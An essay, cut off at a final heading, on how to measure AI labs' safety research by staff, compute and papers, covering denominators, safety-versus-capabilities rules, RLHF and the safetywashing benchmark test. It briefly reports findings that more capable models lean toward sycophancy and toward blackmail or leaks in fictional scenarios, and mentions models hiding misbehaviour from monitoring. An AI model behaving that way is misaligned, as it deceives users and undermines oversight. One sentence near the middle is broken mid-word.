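# How to Measure the Safety Research That AI Organizations Produce

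## What can be counted, and what the count is meant to show

AI safety research is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes interpreting a model's internal workings, testing whether a model deceives its users, and stopping users from building weapons with it. Some studies count biased or unreliable answers as harm, while others count only the dangers of very capable systems. The companies that build the leading models do some of this research alongside capabilities research, which lets AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. They say they invest heavily in safety. Outsiders who want to check this have mostly resorted to counting the papers a company publishes, the people it employs, and the money and computing power it uses.

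These counts can give very different impressions. Parmy Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* put full-time safety staff at about 3.4% of the workforce of four leading labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put safety work at about 6% of the computing power the company uses for research and development. Safety papers made up 8.3% of those that the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026.

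The three figures can all be true because they describe four companies, one company and a whole field that includes universities. But measures of a single company could easily vary as widely. A company might employ 3,000 people, 90 of them on safety, and give the safety staff 6% of its research computing. If it keeps most of its capabilities findings secret for commercial reasons, 30 of the 60 papers it publishes in a year might be about safety. Its safety share would then be 3% by staff, 6% by computing and 50% by papers. All three figures would be accurate, but a critic would quote the 3% and the company's press office the 50%.

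### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The counts differ partly because they measure different stages, from inputs to outputs to outcomes. Inputs are the people, money and computing power that go into research. Outputs are what the research produces, such as papers, datasets and testing tools. Outcomes are what changes as a result, and the outcome that matters here is safer systems.

Suppose a company hires ten researchers to find out whether its models behave worse when there are no signs of monitoring. The inputs are ten salaries and the chips the team uses. The outputs after a year are three published papers and a testing tool. The hoped-for outcome is that the next model misbehaves less in secret, or at least that the company catches the misbehavior in time. But the team may find nothing, the engineers who train the next model may ignore the papers, or the fix may work in the laboratory and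 fail in use. The payroll would still show ten safety researchers in all of these cases, and the publication list would still show three papers in most of them.

The main reason not to measure outcomes directly is that nobody has a good way to do so. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities precisely because it is harder to measure, since it becomes hard to tell whether safety is improving at all if a system tries to hide its misbehaviour. Outcomes are also hard to credit to a single organization. A company's model may be safer because of a technique that a university published, in which case the outcome is real but we learn little from it about the company's own research.

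Companies sometimes report on outcomes. The assessment in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) starts with the company's progress toward the goal "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". That is the right kind of outcome to care about, but it has no natural unit, and the company is assessing itself.

Computing power is at the opposite extreme. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process." Chips are physical objects, and software can log which job ran on which chip and for how long. But the log can't show whether the job was worth running, so an hour of chip time counts the same whether the safety experiment was careless or brilliant.

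Input counts are still useful. They come close to directly measuring how much a company is willing to spend on safety, but readers go wrong when they treat them as a measure of how safe the company's systems are. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

### The units: working time and computing power

Analysts often count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. The total can be much lower than the headcount. Suppose a safety team lists 40 people on its web page. If 20 of them work on safety full time and the other 20 spend a quarter of their week on it, the team has 25 FTE.

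Both numbers also leave out research that AI systems do themselves, which is no longer a trivial amount. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). As this share grows, FTE figures will become a less and less accurate measure of how much research a team gets done.

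Computing power, or compute, is used for both training and inference. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers by running the model over data again and again. Inference is running the model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. Both use the same kinds of chip, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the basic unit is the GPU-hour, one chip running for one hour. Because a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one, analysts usually convert computing power into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

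R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, training and other internal research, rather than for serving customers. Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Safety's share of "training compute" is therefore ambiguous, because a writer could mean a share of these final runs alone or of all R&D compute.

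*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) separates external inference, which serves customers, from internal inference, which includes testing models, running the company's own coding agents, and generating the practice attempts from which a model learns during training. It puts safeguard classifiers, the models that screen customer traffic for misuse, in a further category. These classifiers protect the public, but they are a running cost of a deployed product, and it is debatable whether they belong in a count of safety *research*.

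### Numerators and denominators

A safety share is the amount of safety research divided by some stated total, such as all papers, all staff, or all R&D compute. People argue a good deal about the numerator, as the next section discusses, but they give the denominator too little attention.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of what a company might disclose. Capabilities R&D takes 64% of its compute, serving customers 19%, non-capabilities R&D 4% and safeguard classifiers 4%. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% is customer traffic that the company later trains on. Simple division turns this one breakdown into at least four safety shares:

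| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | All R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and safeguard classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities R&D and safeguard classifiers | All R&D compute plus the classifiers | 11.1% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, and the company has not moved a single chip.

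Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. At a company with that split, a safety share of 6% of R&D compute is about 3% of all compute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on the machines of cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether this capacity belongs in the developer's total, partly because the developer may be unable to move it to research. Anthropic pays for this capacity and books all of the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked 20% of the revenue. A denominator built from the companies' own accounts will therefore include different things for each.

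Staff totals have a similar weakness. In a study of job postings, Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If those openings turn into hires, the safety share of all staff will tend to fall even if the research department stays the same. Dividing by research staff instead would avoid this, but an outsider would then have to work out who counts as research staff.

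### Level, share and trend

The level of safety research is the absolute amount, such as 90 people or a given number of GPU-hours. The level and the share can move in opposite directions, and often will in a fast-growing industry. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

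An imaginary lab's R&D compute grows at that pace, from 100 units to 400 in a year. The lab uses 10 units for safety in the first year and 20 in the second. The level of safety compute doubles, but its share of the total falls from 10% to 5%. Compute for all other R&D grows from 90 units to 380.

Whether this lab is doing better or worse depends on how one thinks the problem grows. If the list of safety problems is more or less fixed, 20 units will get through it faster than 10, and the level is what matters. If each gain in capabilities brings new problems, safety research has to keep up with capabilities research, and the halved share is bad news. Chan and colleagues list whether safety research will keep pace among the key uncertainties about automating AI research, so it would be rash to build either assumption into a measure without stating it.

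A lab's safety share can also rise without any additional safety research, if the lab cuts its capabilities budget and leaves its safety budget alone. Someone who wants AI development to slow down may still welcome the cut for its own sake. And a small lab with a share of 20% may well do less safety research than a very large lab with a share of 2%.

Anthropic's figure covers a single week, July 13 to 20. Research computing is uneven, so a big training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and a gap between runs would have raised it. A series of such figures would be much more useful than any one of them, and Dean and Larsen suggest publishing one every two weeks. But the series can show a trend only if the company counts the same way each time. If it changes its definition of safety work between two reports, or starts to count its cloud partners' chips, the reported share will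 change even if the research doesn't.

### Who uses the numbers

The best measure depends on the decision it will be used for, and the people who ask for these figures face quite different decisions.

A grantmaker wants to know where the next dollar would do the most good. A company-wide safety share is almost useless for this. The grantmaker needs to know how much work is being done on each topic across all organizations, since a field can look well covered overall while some topics are neglected. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three largest machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, only nine were about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its overseers. This is the right sort of number to start from, though a grantmaker would want to check whether control work appears elsewhere before calling it a gap.

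Someone looking for a job in safety research cares about the size and direction of particular teams. Job postings are an obvious but unreliable source for this. Epoch AI points out that they show the roles a company hopes to fill, not its current staff, so a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and one listing may lead to ten hires or none.

Journalists need a figure that readers can grasp at once and use to compare companies. Headcount works well for this. Olson wrote that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and no statistic about GPU-hours would be as easy to picture. But headcount is imprecise. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, complained that the count did not define what it was measuring.

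A regulator first needs a number that companies can't fake. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check that a company splits the computing they can see as it claims, and that it has no other computing they can't see. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but a journalist couldn't use the totals to compare companies.

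A regulator may also need to draw the numerator differently. Some work is mixed, meaning that it advances both safety and capabilities. A funder who wants to know how much is going on in a safety topic has good reason to include it. Dean and Larsen, whose aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development, count it all as capabilities, because otherwise a company could carry on making its models more capable under the name of safety. The same experiment ends up on opposite sides of the ledger, and for their respective purposes both choices seem correct to me-

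asurers of either kind.

Only the companies themselves can see what each team is working on and how much AI tools speed it up. Chan and colleagues advise them to track whether automation is helping safety research as much as capabilities research, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI systems do research tasks. Randomized trials that compare human and AI work could address the same question but would take much more effort. A company that found its capabilities teams speeding up twice as fast as its safety teams would have reason to move people or chips between them, even if the safety teams' share of headcount had not changed.

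## Deciding what counts as safety research

Calculating a safety share requires deciding which papers, people or GPU-hours to count as safety research. Measurers have to decide which harms count and where safety research ends and capabilities research begins, and people often confuse these two decisions. A paper on gender bias in hiring software is hard to classify only because many measurers don't treat bias as a safety problem. Nobody expects the work to make AI systems more powerful. A paper on making models follow instructions more closely is hard to classify because of the boundary with capabilities research. Almost everyone agrees that a system that ignores its instructions could do damage, but a system that follows them is also a better product.

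### Which harms count

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, count research that could help developers build AI systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks." This includes research on preventing a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon, or a system from causing a disaster nobody intended, but not research on preventing a hiring tool from marking down women. They also exclude some work on large-scale risks that they think may well be valuable, such as correcting problems in systems already on the market, making models harder to steal, and using AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks.

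*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) surveys a much broader range of safety research, including work on bias and on models repeating popular misconceptions. Others would add work on privacy, or on harms that appear only after release, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot.

The narrow and broad definitions roughly match two research communities that developed separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call them AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety in this sense grew out of worries about systems far more intelligent than people, and its researchers work on keeping such systems under control. AI ethics grew out of the study of technology and society. Its researchers study who is harmed when institutions rely on algorithms, and they tend to trace these harms to historical inequities that the systems encode and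 spread.

The case for the narrow definition rests mostly on how large the harm is and whether anyone could undo it. Harm from a biased hiring tool can be remedied, since the company can retrain the tool and a court can compensate the applicants. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) points out that evaluation after the event doesn't work when a single failure would be irreversible. Someone who thinks such a failure is at all likely will want to know how much work goes into preventing it, and they can't learn that from a total that also includes studies of offensive language. A more practical argument, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be important but are hard for engineers to turn into changes to a model. This seems a weak reason to leave bias out of a count, since plenty of bias research is technical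 and has its own benchmarks.

The main argument from the ethics side, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that biased and unreliable systems hurt people now, especially marginalized groups, and that money and researchers devoted to an improbable catastrophe are unavailable to help them. On this view, they have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. A broad count also has an advantage for measurement, because researchers can observe present harms and check whether a fix reduced them, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

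A measurer doesn't have to settle this argument, but the numbers differ a lot depending on which side the count takes. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched some of each. The safety-only papers are 2.8% of the whole collection. Adding the 609 brings the share to 3.4%, and adding the ethics papers as well brings it to 6.3%. (All of these shares are probably higher than for machine learning in general, because three of the twelve conferences specialize in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI.)

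The communities also study some of the same problems under different names. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found that ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from capabilities that AI systems might gain. But both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics researchers may use "transparency" to mean something close to what safety researchers call "interpretability".

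This overlap causes trouble for anyone who searches by keyword, because the communities have little contact. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers from the same community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, and 95.4% of papers came out as disengaged. Disengagement need not mean hostility, since a paper on a narrow technical point gets the lowest scores if it never mentions the other field. Only 32 papers fell into the category of radical confrontation. Still, a list of search terms taken from one community's surveys will miss a good deal of relevant work by the other.

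### Five rules for separating safety from capabilities

After choosing which harms to cover, a measurer faces the harder decision of what counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Measurers can choose from at least five rules for drawing one.

The simplest way to decide what counts as safety research is to go by what the authors say they are trying to do. Authors know things about their work that an outsider doesn't, and their aim affects what they do next. A team that wants to prevent accidents will follow up the findings that bear on accidents. Many people also see a moral difference between setting out to make AI more powerful and doing so as a side effect. However, authors can easily claim an aim they don't have, and even a sincere aim can be a poor guide to how others will use the work. For example,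 GPQA's authors hoped that its graduate-level science questions would allow realistic experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as one of its two measures of general capability.

Sorting papers by topic avoids the question of motive. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand, then had a language model check the papers that matched. Others can rerun a procedure like this and see whether they get the same result, which is a big advantage when the result is going to be controversial. But the kind of work done under a topic's name can change. "Scalable oversight" originally meant ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully evaluate. Ren and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly use the term for feedback on a model's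 reasoning process and for better performance in mathematics. A count by topic would include this newer work along with the original kind.

In principle, it would be better to count research that lowers risk after accounting for its side effects. This net-effect rule comes closest to what people want from safety research. Ren and colleagues use a related idea, differential safety progress, for technical improvements that help a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties. Such improvements don't always lower risk. Suppose a new training method makes an AI agent 20% less likely to cause an accident on any given task, and companies respond by giving agents twice as many tasks. There will be 1.6 times as many accidents, even though the agent is safer on each task.

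The net-effect rule requires knowing the net effect, which nobody can observe. When AI Futures Project modelled a requirement that companies devote 25% of their compute to safety research, it had to assume how much the side effects would help capabilities, and it chose the equivalent of an extra 5% of compute. That may be a sensible guess, but it is hard to see how anyone would check it. Experts who disagree about where the danger lies will also disagree about whether the net effect is good or bad, so a count under this rule may depend more on which expert does the counting than on what the company did.

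A funder may care less about total risk than about what would happen without its money, which suggests leaving out any work the company would have done anyway for profit. Delaney and colleagues' analysis shows how one might apply this rule, though they didn't use it to decide what to count. They considered whether each type of research would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. They found three neglected areas where they didn't expect these incentives to become much stronger: building models that misbehave on purpose so that researchers can study them, preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, and designing systems that are safe from the start. Research in these areas probably adds something the market wouldn't have supplied.

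Here too, the measurer has to guess what the company would have done in other circumstances. The rule could also make the count fall while companies did more safety research. This would happen if governments made developers pay for all the damage their systems cause, because a great deal of safety research would then become profitable.

Under the fifth rule, the strict one, any work that benefits capabilities counts as capabilities research. Its main advantage, and the reason Dean and Larsen adopted it, is that it leaves a company little room to pass capabilities work off as safety. They apply it above all to experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these.

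Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, and they devote Supplement C of their proposal to where the line should go. Their main text is a little inconsistent. They put "any positive capabilities effects" on the capabilities side, but they also define non-capabilities R&D as work with minimal side effects of this kind, so a project with a tiny benefit to capabilities fits both descriptions. They don't think the exact wording matters much, as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in ways that advance capabilities a lot.

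Westover and Sheffield (2026) take up the same problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply the same way in most cases, and under which cutting compute for capabilities would substantially slow AI progress even if companies adjusted or redescribed their work to avoid the cut. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet these criteria. They prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies spend the remaining compute on safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information. If this narrower definition proves too hard to enforce, they would consider dropping its exemption for "narrow safety activities."

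Westover and Sheffield say they would much rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than let useful capabilities work through. That makes sense for a limit on AI development, but a count this strict will understate how much safety research a company does. They also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That is fine for limiting compute, but it would be a serious mistake in a count of papers or staff, since a theorist may do important safety research on a whiteboard.

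### Five hard cases

The choice of rule has little effect on how a paper proposing a faster chip is classified, but it matters a great deal for work with both protective and commercial uses. Five examples of such work come up often. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Interpretability research aims to explain what happens inside a model. Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to withstand prompts designed to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. Dangerous-capability tests check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguard classifiers screen a released system's traffic for misuse.

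The verdicts here are judgement calls, and a careful measurer could reverse several of them.

| Work | Stated aim | Topic | Net effect on risk | Beyond what profit explains | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Safety in the early work, often usefulness now | Safety, if the list includes alignment | Disputed | Mostly no | Capabilities |
| Interpretability | Usually safety | Safety | Probably lowers risk | Often yes, less so for tools that help fix products | Safety, unless the findings improve training |
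| Resistance to jailbreaks | Safety | Safety | Lowers the risk of misuse | Partly, since scandals are costly | Mostly safety |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Safety | Safety | Probably lowers risk, if someone acts on the results | Partly, depending on regulation | Safety, unless developers train toward the test |
| Safeguard classifiers | Safety | Safety, if running a service counts as research | Lowers the risk of misuse | Partly | A separate category for Dean and Larsen |

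Whether interpretability work counts as safety research can change even when its topic stays the same. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward problems it could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. The new work may well do more for safety. But a tool that finds the cause of a dangerous answer can often find the cause of a useless one too, so more of the work might now fail the strict rule, while a count by topic would stay the same.

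Dangerous-capability tests have a less obvious side effect. A good test of whether an AI agent can carry out a long and risky task also describes what an agent developer might try to achieve next. This seems minor compared with the value of knowing what a model can do, and few people would drop such tests from a count of safety research because of it, but the strict rule, read literally, would exclude them.

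Inventing a better safeguard classifier is research in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether the compute used to run one should count. A count of papers will include only the invention, while a count of compute that includes classifiers will measure mostly their daily operation, which grows with the number of customers.

### The dispute over RLHF

The total can depend heavily on whether RLHF counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues put 31 of the 80 company safety papers they found into a category for improving human feedback, so excluding all such work would cut the count by 39%.

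In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the original model to make highly rated answers more likely. This means they don't need a formula for a good answer, which nobody knows how to write.

People who defend RLHF as safety work can point out that, as Delaney and colleagues note, researchers initially developed it as a safety technique. Those researchers worried that an AI system would follow its instructions exactly and ruin everything the instructions failed to mention, as King Midas's wish did. A system that learns from people's reactions is more likely to pick up what they left out. On this view, RLHF concerns how readily people can direct a system toward their goals, which is separate from what the system can do. Some defenders add that a system's abilities may carry over to new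 situations while its goals don't, so alignment needs its own research however capable models become.

RLHF has also had practical results. Delaney and colleagues judge that RLHF and a variant in which AI systems supply the feedback are reasonably effective at stopping chatbots from answering offensively or insensitively. RLHF has also given later researchers a problem to work on. People can't give useful feedback on work they don't understand, so the method gets harder to apply as models improve. Proposed remedies include having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If these remedies count as safety research, it would be strange to say that RLHF had nothing to do with safety.

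Critics answer that people like intelligent assistants. If human raters prefer correct code to broken code, training on their preferences teaches the model to write better code. Ren and colleagues make a sharper version of this complaint under the name "business alignment". They argue that human values get reduced to preferences, which in practice are preferences about code completion, summaries and copy editing, so a model that scores well on them is good at office work. Preferences are also a doubtful guide to what is good for people, since users can prefer a product that misleads them or that they will regret using. Even making a model more polite has commercial value, because a chatbot that insults its users is hard to sell.

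Ren and colleagues put little trust in such arguments on either side and looked at test scores instead. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, and MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations in a way meant to match human preferences. The models that did well on both were mostly the more generally capable ones. Some of the best base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models.

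This is good evidence that a high preference score doesn't show a model to be safe, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF itself. Measuring what RLHF does for safety would require testing a single model for harmful behaviour before and after the training. A ranking of different models can't show this effect. Ren and colleagues note that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them, so the benchmarks could also miss any success in preventing them.

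The two sides may mostly agree about the facts. Both could accept that RLHF began as safety research, made chatbots less offensive, and also made them far more useful to paying customers. They would still have to choose a rule for classifying it. The early papers count as safety research if judged by their stated aim, but most of the recent work doesn't count under the profit rule, since any company selling a chatbot has an obvious motive to do it. A measurer can reduce the problem by splitting the category. Research into where human feedback goes wrong, or how to supervise work that people can't check, has a good claim to be safety research, but the routine use of RLHF to prepare the next product has little claim.

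### A test for safety benchmarks

The comparison with general capability comes from a statistical test that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2024. They were worried about safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If bigger models automatically get higher scores on a "safety" benchmark, a company can improve its score without doing any safety research.

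To run the test, the researcher first collects the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks, and rescales them so that each benchmark has the same average and spread. The researcher then combines each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Finally, the researcher ranks the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

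In an invented example, five models take two capability benchmarks (knowledge and mathematics) and two safety benchmarks (truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks).

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.8 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 25 | −1.1 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 0.2 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.5 | 55 | 50 |
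| E | 80 | 70 | 2.2 | 80 | 55 |

With only two capability benchmarks, the method gives them equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by the square root of 2. The models rank in the same order on the truthfulness quiz as on capability, except that C and D swap places. The formula for the correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. S is 2 for the quiz, which gives a correlation of 90%, and 22 for jailbreak resistance, which gives −10%. A developer could raise its quiz score just by training a more capable model, but that wouldn't reliably improve its jailbreak resistance.

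Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks, 27 base models and 26 chat models. A single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, which is a lot for one number. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, and they found an average of 67.5% between pairs of capability benchmarks. They treat anything below 40% as low. Their results for chat models varied widely:

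| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
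| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The researchers tentatively suggest that models' knowledge of ethics improves with capability, while their behaviour may not. More capable models were better at recognizing what is wrong, but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Chatbot training can't be the whole explanation, because base models showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −65.6% between capability and avoiding sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the capability score with the amount of computing power used in training, the correlations were 79.8% for MT-Bench and 83.1% for TruthfulQA, so scores on both benchmarks were closely related to training compute.

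There are two reasons not to use the test as a verdict on research. First, it applies to benchmarks, and much safety research doesn't aim to raise a benchmark score. Second, comparing different models can be misleading. Across chat models, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy. But Ren and colleagues accept that the score may work well for comparing techniques on a single model, which is how a researcher developing such a technique would use it.

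Capability and safety scores might also be highly correlated because the companies that train the most capable models are rich and may spend the most on safety too. Their models would then score well on both even if the safety scores came entirely from safety research. Some dangers also shrink as models improve, since a more competent system makes fewer mistakes. The correlation then means that the benchmark is a poor measure of *extra* safety effort, but the danger may still be important.

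A low correlation with capability proves even less, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations need separate treatment. A benchmark with a correlation of −66.8% is no use for safetywashing, because scaling up makes the score worse, but it is still closely tied to capability.

Later work has made the results look more fragile. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. They ranked 20 models on R-Judge and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 76% with F1, the benchmark's usual score, but 16% when they counted only how often a model correctly cleared harmless records. The same answers can therefore put the correlation above or below the 40% line, depending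 on how they are scored. The choice of models matters too, since the 16% had been 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark of harmful tasks was also strong with seven models and gone with 18. The test therefore needs a large and varied set of models.

Wang and colleagues also found that always answering "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69 on R-Judge, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. Comparing scores with capability therefore cannot reveal every fault in a benchmark. However, one of their results fits the earlier pattern for behaviour. In fictional scenarios, more capable models tended to do worse at refraining from blackmail or leaks, with a correlation of −44%.

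*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Capability benchmarks for supposedly different skills, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as much as benchmarks for the same skill did, which supports using a single capability score. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, however, often agreed only weakly, so "bias" or "refusal" may mean something different from one benchmark to the next. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. Part of the correlation between a multiple-choice benchmark like TruthfulQA and capability could therefore come from the format, since many capability tests are also multiple-choice.

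The clearest case of a mislabelled benchmark is BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Its ambiguous questions lack the information needed for an answer, so a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype. Its clear questions supply that information, and answering them mostly requires careful reading. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the clear ones, and criticized Google DeepMind for reporting the clear ones as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ was often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

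People measuring an organization's research will find the test most useful for checking particular claims. If a paper's evidence of greater safety is a higher TruthfulQA score, they should check whether the model also became more capable. A gain on a single model whose general capability stayed the same is much better evidence than a new model's place in a ranking.

### Publishing the rule

None of these rules is good enough to use alone, and readers can't interpret a result without knowing which rule produced it. Measurers should at least publish their rule with the result, stating which harms count, how they separate safety from capabilities, and how they treat mixed work. Even Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute depends on that last choice. A few worked examples of borderline cases will help readers more than a long definition.

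Readers should also be able to check how the measurer applied the rule. This is easy for papers, because the measurer can publish the whole list and say whether each one counted. Confidential projects are harder to check. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company describe a random sample of its non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, with larger projects more likely to be in the sample. Readers could then judge whether the work looked like safety research. Labeling each item by type of harm would also let readers who care only about large-scale accidents leave out the work on bias.

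The most useful step is to report the result under at least two rules, one generous and one strict. Counting by topic works well as the generous rule because other people can repeat the count. Suppose a company publishes 200 papers in a year, 40 of them on safety topics: 16 on RLHF, 12 on interpretability, six on jailbreaks and six on dangerous-capability tests. The strict rule removes the RLHF papers and four interpretability papers whose findings improved the company's training methods. The safety share is then 20% by topic and 10% under the strict rule. The difference is 20 papers of mixed work, which readers can look up and argue about. If the next year's figures are 25% and 10%, mixed work accounts for all the growth in the share by topic.

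## Collecting and classifying publications

Applying any of these rules to real papers takes seven steps. The measurer chooses where to look, decides which papers belong to the organization, removes duplicates, defines the categories, sorts the papers into them, checks the results against human readers' classifications, and publishes the data. The early steps need the most care because people who check the final list won't see the papers left out of it.

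### Choosing the sources

Delaney and colleagues looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the posts on the companies' websites by hand and wrote a program to search arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The program selected papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Both searches would miss a paper that had no safety term in its title and never appeared on the company's website.

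This seems to have happened often. A reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research checked the data that Delaney and colleagues had published and estimated that about half of that research was missing. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the papers the reader listed had matched neither search. They declined to add them because they hadn't made a similar extra effort for the other two companies. This was reasonable for comparing companies, but it left Google DeepMind's total too low.

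They also let each company decide what counts as a paper. They included one of Anthropic's informal research updates because Anthropic's website called it a paper, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts that the reader thought were just as substantial. A company that calls more of its posts papers will get a higher count under this policy.

Conference proceedings are a tidier source. The list of accepted papers is complete and public, and the papers have been peer-reviewed. The list also includes papers on other topics, which makes it possible to calculate the share that are about safety. But proceedings leave out anything a company releases in another form, which can be a large part of its work.

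Another approach is to follow citations. The 2026 project *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude models then read the 3,000 or so that looked most clearly like safety research. Following citations can find papers that keyword searches would miss because they use unexpected terms. But the resulting collection favors the topics of the first 350 papers and misses work that people don't cite in the usual way. Readers soon noticed that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published much of the early interpretability research.

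### Matching papers to organizations

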